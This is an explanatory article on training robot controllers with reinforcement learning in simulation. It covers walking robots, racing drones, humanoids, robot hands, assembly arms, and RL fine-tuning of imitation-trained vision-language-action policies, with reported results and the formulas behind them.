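A policy trained with randomisation may walk too cautiously because it has to work on both ice and rubber. Randomisation also did not fully prepare ANYmal for the real robot's map of the ground, which was built from laser scans and was worse than the simulated one, especially at speed. Rudin and colleagues therefore limited the real robot to 0.6 metres per second. It climbed stairs and crossed obstacles at that speed, but the experiment is better evidence that a policy can be trained quickly than that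 the robot can walk fast.

### Four minutes of motor data

ANYmal's motors were its hardest part to simulate. Each drives its joint through a spring, and several layers of software add delays. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) solved this in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* by measuring the motors instead of describing them in equations. They made the robot step in place at different speeds, pushed it around by hand and recorded all twelve joints for less than four minutes, which gave them over a million samples.

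A small neural network then learned to predict each motor's torque from the joint's speed and the gap between its target and actual positions, at that moment and over the previous 0.02 seconds. Its average error was 0.74 newton-metres, compared with 3.55 for a model of a perfect motor. When Hwangbo and colleagues trained a walking policy with the perfect-motor model, the real robot couldn't take a single step without falling. A policy trained with detailed motor equations, which they had tuned for over a week, did no better.

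With the learned motor model, the policy reached 1.5 metres per second on the real robot, against a previous record of 1.2. In a test with random commands, its average speed error was 0.14 metres per second and it used 78 watts of mechanical power, compared with 0.23 and 97 watts for the best conventional controller. A separate policy got the robot back on its feet from all nine positions the researchers tried, including almost upside down. The team spent about two days designing the rewards for walking but a week on those for getting up, because it is hard to quantify which movements might damage the robot.

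### A teacher that knows the ground

On rough ground, a robot without cameras has to work out from its joint and motion readings whether it is on a rock or in a hole. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, found that RL alone couldn't learn this in a reasonable time. They therefore used RL to train a teacher that received the exact shape of the ground around each foot, the friction and the contact forces from the simulator. They then trained a student to imitate the teacher using only a recent history of those readings from the joints and body.

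Training the student minimised

L = (ā − a)² + (l̄ − l)²

where ā and a are the actions of the teacher and student. The teacher compresses what it knows about the ground into a list of numbers, l̄, and l is the student's estimate of that list. The second term pushes the student to infer the ground from how the legs have just moved.

The researchers used DAgger, with the teacher labelling the situations that the student reached. The teacher was a program that could label millions of situations, so the time this would take a human expert was no longer an obstacle.

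The simulated ground was always rigid, but the real robot walked through mud, snow, running water and thick vegetation. It also carried a 10 kg load, nearly a quarter of its weight, though the simulation had never included one. When a foot caught on a step, the robot lifted it higher on the next try, although nobody had programmed this reflex. Lee and colleagues argue from these results that a simulator doesn't have to reproduce everything a robot will meet. In an underground search contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, the policy replaced the team's conventional controller and controlled two ANYmals in four one-hour missions without a failure.

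But a blind robot senses the ground only by touching it, so it can't avoid a cliff it is steered towards. Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, added a map of the ground built from laser or camera data. Such maps are often wrong. A shiny floor can look like a trench, and tall grass like a wall. During training, the researchers put errors and gaps in the student's maps, so it learned to rely on the map when it matched what the robot felt underfoot and to ignore it otherwise.

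The new policy walked at 1.2 metres per second, twice as fast as the blind one. It reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 cm, while the blind policy began to fail at 20 cm. ANYmal completed a 2.2 km mountain hike in 78 minutes, two minutes longer than a hiking planner's estimate for people. It never fell, though the team stopped to change batteries and reattach one of the robot's shoes.

Later work made four-legged robots more athletic. In *ANYmal Parkour* (2023), a robot climbed onto a platform 90 cm high, using the full power of some of its motors. In *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026), a single policy running on the robot's own computer handled stairs, hurdles, gaps and fallen branches. The robot briefly reached 6 metres per second when jumping down.

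### Racing drones against champions

Drone racing leaves less room for caution. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, trained a policy called Swift to fly three laps of a 75-metre course with seven gates. At each step the reward was

r = λ₁(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) + view + smoothness − crash

The first term rewards the distance, d, that the drone closes on the next gate, weighted by λ₁. A faster drone passes more gates in the same time and so collects more reward. The view term rewards keeping the next gate in the camera's view, which helps the drone work out where it is. A crash subtracts 5 points and ends the attempt. Training the policy with PPO took 50 minutes and used 100 simulated drones.

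Kaufmann and colleagues corrected their simulator with real flight data instead of randomising its physics. They flew the real drone for about 50 seconds, measured how its movements and position estimates differed from the simulation, added those differences to the simulator and trained the policy further. In their simulated races with realistic errors, a policy trained with domain randomisation couldn't finish a lap. Neither could a conventional controller following the mathematically fastest path, although it had been the quickest under ideal conditions. An accurate simulator seems to help more than a varied one when a machine is working at the limit of what it can do.

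Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, who had a week to practise on the course. If the racers were evenly matched, Swift would win at least 15 about one time in five, so the wins alone don't prove it was the better racer. Its times are stronger evidence. Its fastest race was half a second quicker than the best human one, and its laps were faster on average and more consistent.

Swift lost ten races, four by hitting a gate and four by colliding with the opponent, which the policy had no information about. It reacted faster than the pilots, with a delay of 40 milliseconds against about 220, and had motion sensors, which people flying by video don't have. But the pilots' cameras refreshed four times as often as Swift's.

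### Humanoids that copy human movement

A reward for speed is enough to make a four-legged robot trot, but it may make a humanoid move in ugly or violent ways. Researchers now often reward humanoids for following a recording of a person's movements. This combines imitation with RL, but differs from behaviour cloning because the recording contains no motor commands. The policy has to learn by trial and error which commands reproduce the movements without a fall.

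*BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science Robotics* in 2026) did this with Unitree's G1. Its main reward adds four terms of the form exp(−error²/σ²), for the position, orientation, speed and rate of rotation of the body parts, where σ sets how large an error is acceptable. The only penalties are for jerky commands, joints near their limits and limbs that hit each other. The simulator pushed the robot and varied only the ground friction, the joint calibration and the torso's centre of mass.

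Most of a three-minute dance is easy, but a cartwheel is hard. The program therefore started more attempts just before the moments where the robot tended to fail. The robot learned one dance in 8,000 updates with this change, but was still failing at the cartwheel after 30,000 without it.

Liao and colleagues used the same training settings for 29 demanding motion clips and ran them on the real robot, including two cartwheels in a row and jumps with a full turn. The robot repeated some short movements five times without falling. This is more evidence than the single performance earlier studies had usually shown, but five successes out of five show only that the true success rate is probably above 55%.

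Full-size machines can now do similar things. *ZEST* (Sleiman, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the RAI Institute and Boston Dynamics, trained the 100 kg Atlas to crawl on its stomach and breakdance. Conventional controllers struggle with such movements because engineers normally have to specify in advance which parts of the body will touch the ground. During training, a simulated force held the robot up during hard passages and faded as the robot improved. Each skill had its own policy, which took about ten hours to train on one graphics processor. In *OmniXtreme* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), one policy performed several extreme movements on real robots.

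### What RL controls in the robots on sale

Boston Dynamics gives the most specific account of RL in a product. Its Spot robot combines a trained policy with an older model-based controller. ANYbotics has also reported using RL, and Figure describes a larger role for it, in which one learned controller controls its humanoid's whole body.

The evidence for other robots is less direct. The G1 is a commercial product, and Unitree staff co-wrote *OmniXtreme*, but neither fact shows which controller Unitree ships on new robots. Viewers also can't tell from video whether Atlas is using RL. Its breakdancing did, but according to Sleiman and colleagues, its famous earlier parkour and dance routines used model predictive control, a conventional method that repeatedly plans a short way ahead.

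Even where RL moves the legs, other software does much of the work.

| Robot | What the learned policy decides | What conventional software does |
|---|---|---|
| Spot, as sold | Part of the walking strategy | The rest of the walking control |
| ANYmal in Miki and colleagues' tests | Joint targets | Maps the ground, drives the joints to their targets |
| G1 in Liao and colleagues' tests | Joint targets | Estimates the robot's position and speed, drives the joints |
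| Swift | Total thrust and turning rates | Tracks position, sets the speed of each motor |

These policies also don't choose where the robot goes; ANYmal's follow a direction from an operator or a separate navigation program. Nikita Rudin, who led the 2021 study and now runs the start-up Flexion Robotics, favours keeping such layers separate. According to TWIML AI's interview with him, *Intelligent Robots in 2026*, Flexion uses a vision-language model to organise the task, a vision-language-action (VLA) model below it, and a learned controller that moves the whole body.

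### Why walking came first

Walking is well suited to simulation. ANYmal's legs are rigid links joined by good bearings, which standard equations describe well. Most of the contact is between its four feet and the ground, which is far simpler to model than the contact between a gripper and a pile of parts. The motors were the main part these equations didn't describe well, but a few minutes of measurements were enough to model them.

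The reward for walking is simple to compute, mostly from the movements of the robot's own body and joints. Small errors are usually harmless. A foot that lands 2 cm from its target can still hold the robot up, and the next step corrects the balance, whereas an arm that misses a tight hole by 2 cm has failed. Drones also have simple physics, with no contact, but at racing speed they can no longer tolerate small errors, which helps to explain why Swift needed real flight data.

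RL also had weaker competition in legged robots than in factory arms, because a legged robot can't cross a field by replaying a fixed motion. Hwangbo and colleagues note that experts used to spend months designing and tuning a conventional walking controller, and had to repeat much of that work for each new manoeuvre. Every robot of the same model can also use the same walking policy, so the training doesn't have to be repeated for each one.

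### Athletic displays and paid work

A backflip shows that the simulator is accurate near the limits of the motors, but it is little evidence that a robot is worth its cost. A dancing robot follows a recorded motion chosen in advance, usually on a flat floor with staff nearby, while an inspection robot has to cross whatever lies between it and the next gauge, every day, without help.

The hike and the underground missions are closer to paid work, but still short. If falls happen at random, 78 minutes without one is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as one every 26 minutes. Four hours without a failure only lowers that limit to one every 80 minutes. Boston Dynamics tested Spot's policy for thousands of hours before releasing it. There is also some evidence of durability from Hwangbo and colleagues' policies, which kept working through three months of heavy use while the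 team added up to 2 kg of equipment and fitted a joint with a spring three times as stiff.

Rudin still considers locomotion far from solved. He sees vision as a major difficulty because camera images add noise, which makes the move from simulation to reality much harder. The experiments support him. Swift could fail if the lighting changed, and the G1 sometimes failed while getting up because its software lost track of its position. A policy's behavior after a failure also affects safety. Liao and colleagues report that robots running RL policies often thrash around after falling or getting stuck. When they used a diffusion policy trained to imitate their RL policies, the robot mostly lay still, so a person could safely pick it up.

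## Robot hands and arms trained in simulation

The method that taught robots to walk has also taught them to turn a block in one hand, fit gears onto shafts and pick up a hammer, but it has worked less reliably for these tasks. In 2018 a robot hand at OpenAI typically turned a block to 50 targets in a row in simulation, but only 13 in reality. By 2024 arms trained in simulation fitted real parts together in about 85% of attempts. At that rate, a busy line would still have hundreds of failures a day. In October 2026 researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA and the University of Washington reported 98% success across twenty assembly tasks, but so far only in simulation.

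One reason for the difference is that the contact involved in handling objects is far more complicated than a foot's contact with the ground. According to *IndustReal* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2023), an accurate simulation of two closely fitting parts can involve 1,000 to 10,000 points of contact. Friction also makes contact change abruptly, because a fingertip sticks until it suddenly slips. *Fifty Failures a Day*, an investor's essay on simulation, gives the example of five fingertips around a jam jar. If each can stick, slip, roll or let go, there are 1,024 (4⁵) combinations, each with different equations.

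Rewards are also harder to design. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a simulated experiment from 2017 in which RL failed to teach a robot to hammer in a nail when the only reward was for finishing the task. A hand-designed dense reward worked after 50 hours of training but produced an awkward grip. With 25 human demonstrations, training took about six hours. OpenAI and NVIDIA looked for ways to train robots without human demonstrations.

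### Turning a block in one hand

Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a five-fingered hand that moves by tendons. They placed a block on its palm and gave the hand an orientation to turn it to, then another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets. At each step the reward was

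r = (angle to the target before the action) − (angle after it)

with 5 points extra for reaching the target and 20 points off for a drop. Any turn in the right direction therefore earned something.

OpenAI trained the policy with PPO and generated about two years of simulated practice every hour. Domain randomisation varied the block's size, the friction, the strength of the motors and much else, and it raised the practice needed to learn the task from about three years to about 100. But on the real hand, the policy trained with randomisation reached a median of 13 targets, compared with zero for the policy trained in a fixed simulator.

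The policy also needed a memory. Without one, the median fell to 3.5. After the policy had handled a simulated block for five seconds, researchers could predict from its memory, with 80% accuracy, whether the block was larger or smaller than average. The policy had apparently learned to infer the block's properties from how the block moved.

In ten trials on the real robot, the number of targets reached ranged from one to all 50. In some failures, the edge of an object caught in a screw hole that the simulator had left out. The hand also broke often, and repairs could change how it behaved. It worked inside a cage where 16 cameras tracked its fingertips. Training in simulation can mean giving up information that the real robot has. The researchers ignored the hand's touch sensors because temperature and air pressure affected the readings in ways that were hard to simulate.

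### The Rubik's cube

A year later, in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) gave the same kind of hand a harder object to manipulate. Ordinary software worked out which moves would solve the cube, and the policy had to carry them out by turning the top face and flipping the whole cube to bring other faces to the top.

The team had tuned the 2018 randomisation by hand for months. This time it automated the tuning. Training began with a single simulated environment. The program widened a range when the policy did well at its edge, such as with the largest cube so far, and narrowed it when the policy did badly. By the end, simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (the real figure is 9.8). Over several months of training, the policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated practice.

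The researchers tested each policy ten times on a scramble that took 43 steps (26 face turns and 17 flips). With sensors inside the cube reporting its face angles, the best policy completed at least half the steps in six trials and all of them in two. With cameras alone, it got halfway in two trials and never finished. Few scrambled cubes need as many as 26 turns, so an ordinary scramble would have been easier. Two successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 56%.

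Each step was fairly reliable. If all steps were equally hard and independent, a 20% chance of completing 43 of them would mean a success rate of about 96% per step (0.963⁴³ ≈ 0.2). The hand could also turn the cube's faces while wearing a rubber glove or with some fingers strapped together, although the researchers didn't measure how often it succeeded.

### Why OpenAI closed its robotics team

OpenAI decided in October 2020 to stop this research, and the decision became public the following July, when co-founder Wojciech Zaremba mentioned it on a podcast (Oitzman, 2021, *OpenAI abandons robotics research*). According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, Zaremba said that OpenAI made enormous progress wherever it had plenty of data, and that a lack of data was holding robotics back. He had expected self-generated data and RL to go very far, but now thought that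 pretraining gave models "100 times cheaper 'IQ points'". The company added that RL from human feedback was bringing faster progress in its RL research.

OpenAI's robot hand project could be short of data even with 13,000 years of simulated practice, because nearly all of that practice was with one object in one hand. It taught the policy little about cups or screwdrivers. Text from the web, by contrast, covers a vast range of subjects, and OpenAI didn't have to build a simulator for each one.

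The closure is weak evidence against the method. Zaremba said that he still believed in the team's approach and that a robotics company would probably have continued it. OpenAI's goal was artificial general intelligence, and language models looked like a quicker route to it. According to The Robot Report, the company later restarted its robotics work.

### Four parts of the sim-to-real gap

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey for the 2026 *Annual Review of Control, Robotics, and Autonomous Systems*, separate differences between simulator and world from the resulting loss of performance. They define the performance gap of a policy π as

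G = |J(π in simulation) − J(π in reality)|

where J is the average return. If J is the average number of targets OpenAI's hand reached in 2018, G is 43.4 − 18.8, or 24.6. A simulator can be wrong in many ways without producing a large G, as long as the policy copes with the errors. Four kinds of difference matter most for hands and arms.

**Contact physics.** Simulators usually replace real contact with simpler models, such as stiff springs, that can let solid objects sink slightly into each other. RL can exploit this. When the *IndustReal* team trained a policy to insert pegs, some of the reward came from attempts in which the simulated peg had passed partly through the wall of the hole. The team discarded every attempt with an overlap of more than 1 mm and multiplied the return of the others by 1 − tanh(d/d₀), where d is the deepest overlap and d₀ sets how strict the penalty is. An overlap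 of half d₀ cuts the return to 54% of its original value. Together, the two measures raised success in simulation to between 85% and 88%, while neither alone raised it above 40%.

Akkaya and colleagues trained a network to estimate the cube's orientation from camera pictures. Without randomised lighting, colours and camera positions, its average error was 4° on simulated pictures and 129° on real ones, no better than random guessing, which would be off by about 127° on average. With randomisation, the error was 6.5° on simulated pictures and 7.8° on real ones. Aljalbout and colleagues note that depth measurements and point clouds (sets of points on the surfaces of objects) usually transfer better than colour images, which are hard to render realistically.

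**Motors and joints.** In each finger of the Shadow hand except the thumb, the two outer joints are linked. OpenAI's first simulator bent both by about the same amount, but in the real hand the joint nearer the palm bends first, so the simulated fingertip was often in the wrong place. Adding a tendon and pulleys to the simulation improved performance significantly. Friction can also make an arm stop just short of its target. *IndustReal* dealt with this by adding each small command to the previous target instead of to the arm's actual position, so the remaining error built up until the motors overcame the friction.

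**Variety of objects.** After further training with an eight-sided prism, OpenAI's 2018 policy reached a median of five targets with a real prism, compared with 13 for the block. It never reached more than a few targets in a row with a ball. The researchers suspected this was because they hadn't randomised the physics of rolling, or because a ball was more sensitive to small flaws in the hand, such as screw holes.

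The gap between simulation and the real robot can also grow after training. When OpenAI reran its 2018 policy in 2019, it reached an average of 4.0 targets, down from 18.8, presumably because the team had modified the hand and the rest of the set-up. A factory that replaces a worn gripper could run into the same problem.

Developers would at least like the simulator to rank policies correctly, and Aljalbout and colleagues recommend checking the correlation between simulated and real scores across several policies. In OpenAI's block tests in 2019, the policy that scored higher in simulation did far worse on the real hand. A policy with hand-tuned randomisation averaged 42.5 targets in simulation and 2.7 on the real hand, while one with automatic randomisation and the same amount of training averaged 40.5 and 13.3.

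### Fitting real parts together

*IndustReal* was one of the first systems to learn assembly in simulation and perform it on a real arm without further training. It covered pegs, gears and electrical plugs, with gaps of about half a millimetre between the parts. Separate policies picked up, carried and inserted the parts, with success rates of 83% to 99% over 600 real trials. The arm also inserted plugs using policies trained only on pegs.

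The conditions were still fairly controlled. The researchers had digital design models of all the parts, stood the loose parts upright and bolted the sockets down. They also put a lot of work into the reward. In simulated insertion, rewards based on three common measures of how well the peg lined up with its hole gave success rates between 2% and 54%. A reward based on the distance between the part's surface and where that surface should end up gave 89%.

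In *AutoMate*, Tang, Akinola and colleagues (2024) tried a much wider range of parts, preparing 100 two-part assemblies. They found that RL alone was ineffective, so they made demonstrations by having a simulated arm pull each assembly apart along 100 different paths, then reversing those paths. The policy earned reward for staying close to a reversed path and for completing the assembly. It still had to learn the right forces and speeds, because only the path can be reversed.

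This produced policies for about 80 of the 100 assemblies that each succeeded roughly 80% of the time or more in simulation. The researchers tested 20 of them on a real arm with 3D-printed parts, and 86.5% of 200 attempts succeeded. A single policy for all 20 assemblies succeeded 84.5% of the time. In a smaller test where the robot also had to find and grasp the part, success rates were between 86% and 90%.

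The arm succeeded about as often in reality as in simulation, so the sim-to-real gap had almost closed for rigid parts with accurate models. Most of the remaining failures would probably have occurred in a perfect simulator too. At a success rate of 86.5%, the arm would fail about 400 times in 3,000 cycles.

### Hands since OpenAI

Training robot hands has become much faster. *DeXtreme* (2022) describes how NVIDIA trained a policy to turn a block in a real hand in 2.5 days on eight graphics processors, whereas OpenAI had needed weeks or months. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, still considers RL in simulation the main method for turning objects in the hand, because people find it hard to demonstrate such movements by remote control. Researchers also now use language models to design some of the rewards. The survey cites Eureka, a system whose rewards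 beat those of human experts in 83% of 29 simulated environments.

*SimToolReal* (Liu, 2026) describes a single simulation-trained policy that picks up a tool, turns it in the hand and uses it, without training on that particular tool or task. The real-world tests covered 24 tasks with 12 everyday objects, from thin markers to heavy hammers. The 120 attempts came to about five per task, which is enough to show that the policy is versatile but not that it is reliable.

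*DexSim2Real* (2026) gives success rates in simulation and in the real world side by side. Its method chooses how to randomise the simulation using feedback from a large pretrained model on how realistic the simulated images look. It also combines several kinds of sensor.

| Task and training method | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place, ordinary randomisation | 93.2% | 71.5% |
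| Pick and place, automatic randomisation | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Pick and place, *DexSim2Real* | 96.8% | 92.3% |
| Tool use, ordinary randomisation | 57.8% | 28.4% |
| Tool use, automatic randomisation | 56.2% | 38.2% |
| Tool use, *DexSim2Real* | 77.2% | 67.8% |

The new method cut the loss in pick and place from about 22 percentage points to under five. Tool use also improved but still lost more than nine points, which would make sense if contact is harder to simulate than images. Across six tasks, the method averaged 78.2% on the real robot without any real demonstrations, compared with 65.1% for the best demonstration-based method in the same tests.

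### AlphaNIST: twenty tasks and one simple reward

In *AlphaNIST*, Zhang, Akinola and colleagues (2026) dropped both the demonstrations and the carefully designed rewards. They tested their policy on a task board from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with twenty parts to fit, including nuts, gears, pegs and electrical connectors. The smallest parts are 4 mm across, and some fit with no gap. The policy earned 1 point when a part came within 1 mm of its final position, and nothing for progress towards it. A small penalty discouraged violent movements.

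An untrained arm would almost never earn that point if it started with the part loose on the table, so the researchers stored a large collection of starting states, in which the part might be loose, already in the gripper, close to its hole or half inserted. Even clumsy movements sometimes succeed when the part starts half inserted. Once the policy can finish from there, it can also succeed from slightly earlier states, because it only has to reach a state from which it can already finish.

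The program chose each starting state with a probability proportional to

ε + √(p(1 − p))

where p is the policy's recent success rate from that state and ε is a small constant that keeps every state in use. The square root is 0.5 when p is 50% and about 0.1 when p is 99%, so a state that the policy solves half the time gets roughly five times as much practice as one it has nearly mastered. At the largest scale, this rule reached 97.4%, compared with 84.3% when the program chose states evenly.

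The researchers also compared one shared policy with twenty separate policies, and the simple reward with a dense reward that gave extra points for reaching and aligning the part.

| Training | Simple reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|
| One policy for all twenty tasks | 98.2% | 17.8% |
| A separate policy for each task | 81.4% | 78.3% |

Using one shared policy helped most with the smallest parts. Separate policies with the simple reward almost never learned to fit the 4 mm peg, the 4 mm rod or the smallest nut, mainly because they couldn't pick the parts up, while the shared policy succeeded more than 98% of the time. It had presumably learned to grasp small parts by practising with larger ones. Training it took 410 hours of graphics-processor time, a fortieth of the total for the twenty separate policies. At 25 actions a second, that training comes to about 65 years of simulated practice,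 less than OpenAI used for its block task.

The poor result for dense rewards is less general than it looks. Zhang's team used the same untuned weights for every task. With four times as many simulated robots, the shared policy with the dense reward reached 77.4%. *IndustReal* had already shown that a good dense reward can make a large difference. The advantage of AlphaNIST's reward is that nobody has to redesign it for each new part.

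The policy found techniques that nobody had specified. It put down a peg it was holding by the middle and picked it up again near one end, which left enough of the peg free to insert. It turned the smallest nut by tapping it repeatedly on one side. In a harder version of the task, separately trained policies had to fit up to ten parts in any order and earned the point only when all were in place. One policy pulled a distant USB connector closer, fitted a rod, and then went back for the connector.

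With ten parts, 84% of attempts succeeded, which corresponds to about 98.3% per part. If a sim-to-real gap lowered the per-part rate by just five percentage points, the chance of completing all ten would fall to about 50%. The 98.2% success rate for single parts is an average over all the starting states, including half-finished ones, so it isn't the rate for parts lying loose on a table.

Zhang's team hasn't yet run the policy on a physical board, where it will be subject to imperfect cameras, delays and real friction. *AutoMate* gives some reason for optimism, because it moved policies from simulation to a real arm of the same model with almost no loss of performance. But *AutoMate*'s parts had gaps of at least half a millimetre, and a nut that tilts slightly on a real thread can jam.

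### More computing power, or more modelling?

Some developers expect scale to close the gap. Ranjay Krishna of the Allen Institute for AI told the newsletter Understanding AI that enough variety in simulation could overcome it. His group generated 5,704 hours of simulated robot movements in 94,200 environments, and a robot using the resulting model could put a real apple on a real plate. The group limited its claim to rigid and hinged objects, excluding tight insertion, cloth, rope and food. Deepak Pathak, who runs Skild AI, is similarly optimistic, but most of the experts the newsletter interviewed were not.

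AlphaNIST is good evidence that more computing power can improve a policy. With the simple reward, raising the number of simulated robots from about 1,000 to 256,000 increased success from 38.6% to 97.4%. This improved the policy at the simulated task but did not make the simulator more accurate. If the simulated friction is wrong in a way that randomisation doesn't cover, more practice may only teach the policy to rely on the error.

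Someone also has to build the simulation. OpenAI's model of the Rubik's cube had 26 pieces that could move in 66 ways, and the researchers had to bevel the edges because perfectly square pieces kept jamming. *AutoMate* needed a digital model of every part, and most of the models needed correcting because the parts overlapped when assembled. In *Fifty Failures a Day*, one founder describes spending weeks calibrating sensors and motors for each new customer. One customer's calibration failed because a lens had a different coating.

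A factory that makes rigid metal parts usually has the design files already, so modelling a new part may take little work. It must still model the fixtures and check the friction, but a thousand arms could share the result. Simulation is much harder to justify for a workshop that handles bags, cables or used goods, because few of them come with a design file and simulators model soft materials poorly. Such a workshop will often find it easier to spend an afternoon recording demonstrations.

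The roboticist Eric Jang once opposed simulation for much this reason. He argued that a researcher can buy a Rubik's cube in a shop but may need weeks to build a convincing simulated one. He changed his mind in 2021, after three years on a project that had avoided simulation, because testing on real robots took so much work. When a general-purpose robot succeeds about half the time, measuring its success rate to within 1.4 percentage points takes about 5,000 trials, and every software change requires new trials. Jang still thought simulators were imperfect, but he concluded that developers of such robots now needed simulation or some other way of testing on a computer.

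His argument holds even for a robot that learns entirely from demonstrations, but only if the simulator ranks policies correctly. OpenAI's simulator did not for the block, so developers still need enough real trials to check the ranking.

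## Refining imitation-trained robots by reinforcement learning in simulation

Several research groups now train a policy to imitate demonstrations, improve it by reinforcement learning in a simulated copy of the task, and return it to the real robot. This approach, called real-to-sim-to-real, has raised average success rates on simulated benchmarks by about 30 percentage points. Gains on real robots have varied more, and the best-documented ones came from methods that also used real recordings before or during the training in simulation.

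### From the real bin to a simulated one and back

Suppose an operator has recorded 50 demonstrations of an arm moving bearing rings from a bin to a conveyor, and the policy cloned from them still drops too many rings. An engineer starts by building a simulated scene, which involves measuring the bin and conveyor, importing the ring's design file and placing a simulated camera where the real one is.

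The simulated motors also have to respond like the real ones. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded one teleoperated movement and replayed its commands in the simulator. They then adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the simulated gripper stayed within about 2 cm of the real gripper's path. An error of that size would ruin a fixed, programmed motion, but a policy with a camera can correct for it as the robot moves. Setting up the simulator for four tabletop tasks took about one working day.

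A policy cloned only from real recordings often does badly in the simulator, because everything there looks slightly different. When Shi and colleagues started RL from such a policy, it still failed almost every time after more than three million steps. They therefore used a program called MimicGen to turn the 20 to 50 real demonstrations of each task into 1,000 simulated ones. A policy cloned from the real and simulated demonstrations together succeeded often enough in the simulator for RL to begin. Skipping this stage and starting from a general pretrained model gave a success rate of zero.

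Next, the program sets up the same pile of rings eight times, and the policy attempts each copy with small random variations. The simulator checks whether a ring is on the belt and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleVLA-RL*, turned such rewards into updates with GRPO, an algorithm that resembles PPO but needs no critic. It calculates the advantage of each attempt from the other attempts in its group:

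Â = (R − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58, so training makes the actions in the two successes more likely and those in the six failures less likely.

If all eight attempts have the same result, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Li and colleagues discard such groups. This removes about one group in six when the success rate is 20%, 85% of groups when it is 98%, and more than 99% when it is 99.9%. The last few failures therefore take far more practice to remove than the first ones, unless the program starts more attempts from difficult piles, as AlphaNIST's did.

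When simulated success stops rising, the engineer tries the policy on the real arm. Shi and colleagues took several versions of a policy from the same training runs, tested them on a real robot, and found that real success generally rose with simulated success, although the two did not track each other exactly. The engineer then uses the failures on the real arm to decide what to change in the simulated scene before another round of practice.

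Some companies want to make the first stage routine. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes the company's purchase of SceniX, whose software turns one physical task into many simulated variations. World Labs plans to use these variations to test policies as well as train them.

### The probability that flow matching doesn't provide

PPO and GRPO both require the probability of an action under the old policy and under the new one. Li and colleagues could read these probabilities directly because they set up their VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, to choose actions from a list, as a language model chooses words. Physical Intelligence's π models instead use flow matching, which turns random numbers into an action in several steps.

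In the earlier bearing-ring example, a starting value of 0.5 cm always led to a grip at 4.0 cm. To find the probability of that grip, a program would need to work out how many starting values end up near 4.0 cm, which depends on how much each step stretches or squeezes the space between them. For a whole chunk of commands, it would have to do this in hundreds of dimensions. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *π_RL*, point out that the calculation is inaccurate when the policy takes only a few steps. The steps also add no randomness, so they give the robot no new variations to try.

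The remedy is to add a little noise at every step:

x′ = x + vδ + σz

Here x is the current value, v is the direction the network predicts, δ is the step length, z is a new random number and σ sets the amount of noise. For a given x, the next value x′ now follows a bell curve centred on x + vδ, and the height of a bell curve is easy to calculate. Multiplying these heights for all the steps gives a probability density for the whole sequence, which PPO can use in place of the missing one.

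Suppose the value is 1.8 cm, the network would move it to 2.9 cm, and σ is 0.3 cm. In one attempt, the noise takes it to 3.2 cm instead, and the robot picks up the ring. Training then shifts the centre of the curve towards 3.2. If it moves from 2.9 to 2.95, the probability ratio for that step is

ρ = exp([(3.2 − 2.9)² − (3.2 − 2.95)²] / (2 × 0.3²)) ≈ 1.17

This ratio is just inside PPO's usual limit of 1.2. With a third as much noise, an equally typical step would be 3.0 cm, and the same half-millimetre shift would give a ratio of 1.45, well over the limit.

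This helps to explain why Chen and colleagues found that adding noise lowered success before RL but raised it afterwards. On one set of simulated tasks, a cloned π0 model succeeded 65% of the time without added noise, 62% with a little and 47% with a lot. After the same amount of RL, and tested without noise, the policy trained with little noise succeeded 73% of the time and the one trained with the most noise 98%. With little noise, training was unstable and far more updates hit PPO's limit.

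Chen and colleagues tried two versions of the remedy. In one, a second network, discarded after training, learns how much noise to add. The other uses a fixed noise schedule and adds a correction to v so that the overall spread of actions stays the same. The two versions performed about equally well. Adding noise at only one randomly chosen step of each action made training about twice as fast.

A real robot action contains many numbers, so small changes in the probability of each one multiply. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a policy that executes five commands of seven numbers each before taking a new observation. If an update made each of those 35 numbers 1% more likely, the probability ratio for the whole action would be 1.42. In the same study, the noise stays on during testing because the policy is meant to keep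 learning while it works. Chen and colleagues switch the noise off for testing. Either choice can be right, but the test should match how the robot will run.

RL also trains less of the network's behaviour than cloning does. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that cloning trains the network at every stage between pure noise and a finished action, whereas PPO trains it only at the few stages the robot passed through during training. A developer who later changes the number of steps from noise to action, perhaps to make the robot respond faster, would be using the network at stages that RL never corrected.

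### Large gains on simulated benchmarks

Li and colleagues tested their method on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots. Across 12 tasks, RL raised the average success rate of a cloned policy from 38% to 69%, while π0, trained by imitation alone, reached 53%. The gains varied widely, with success rising from 28% to 88% at hitting a block with a hammer but only from 38% to 45% at placing one object to the left of another.

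RL can also replace many demonstrations, at least in a simulator. On ten long tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, a policy cloned from a single demonstration of each task succeeded 17% of the time. RL raised this to 92%, compared with 87% for a policy cloned from all 50 demonstrations of each task. The comparison leaves out the work of building the simulator, which the benchmark supplies.

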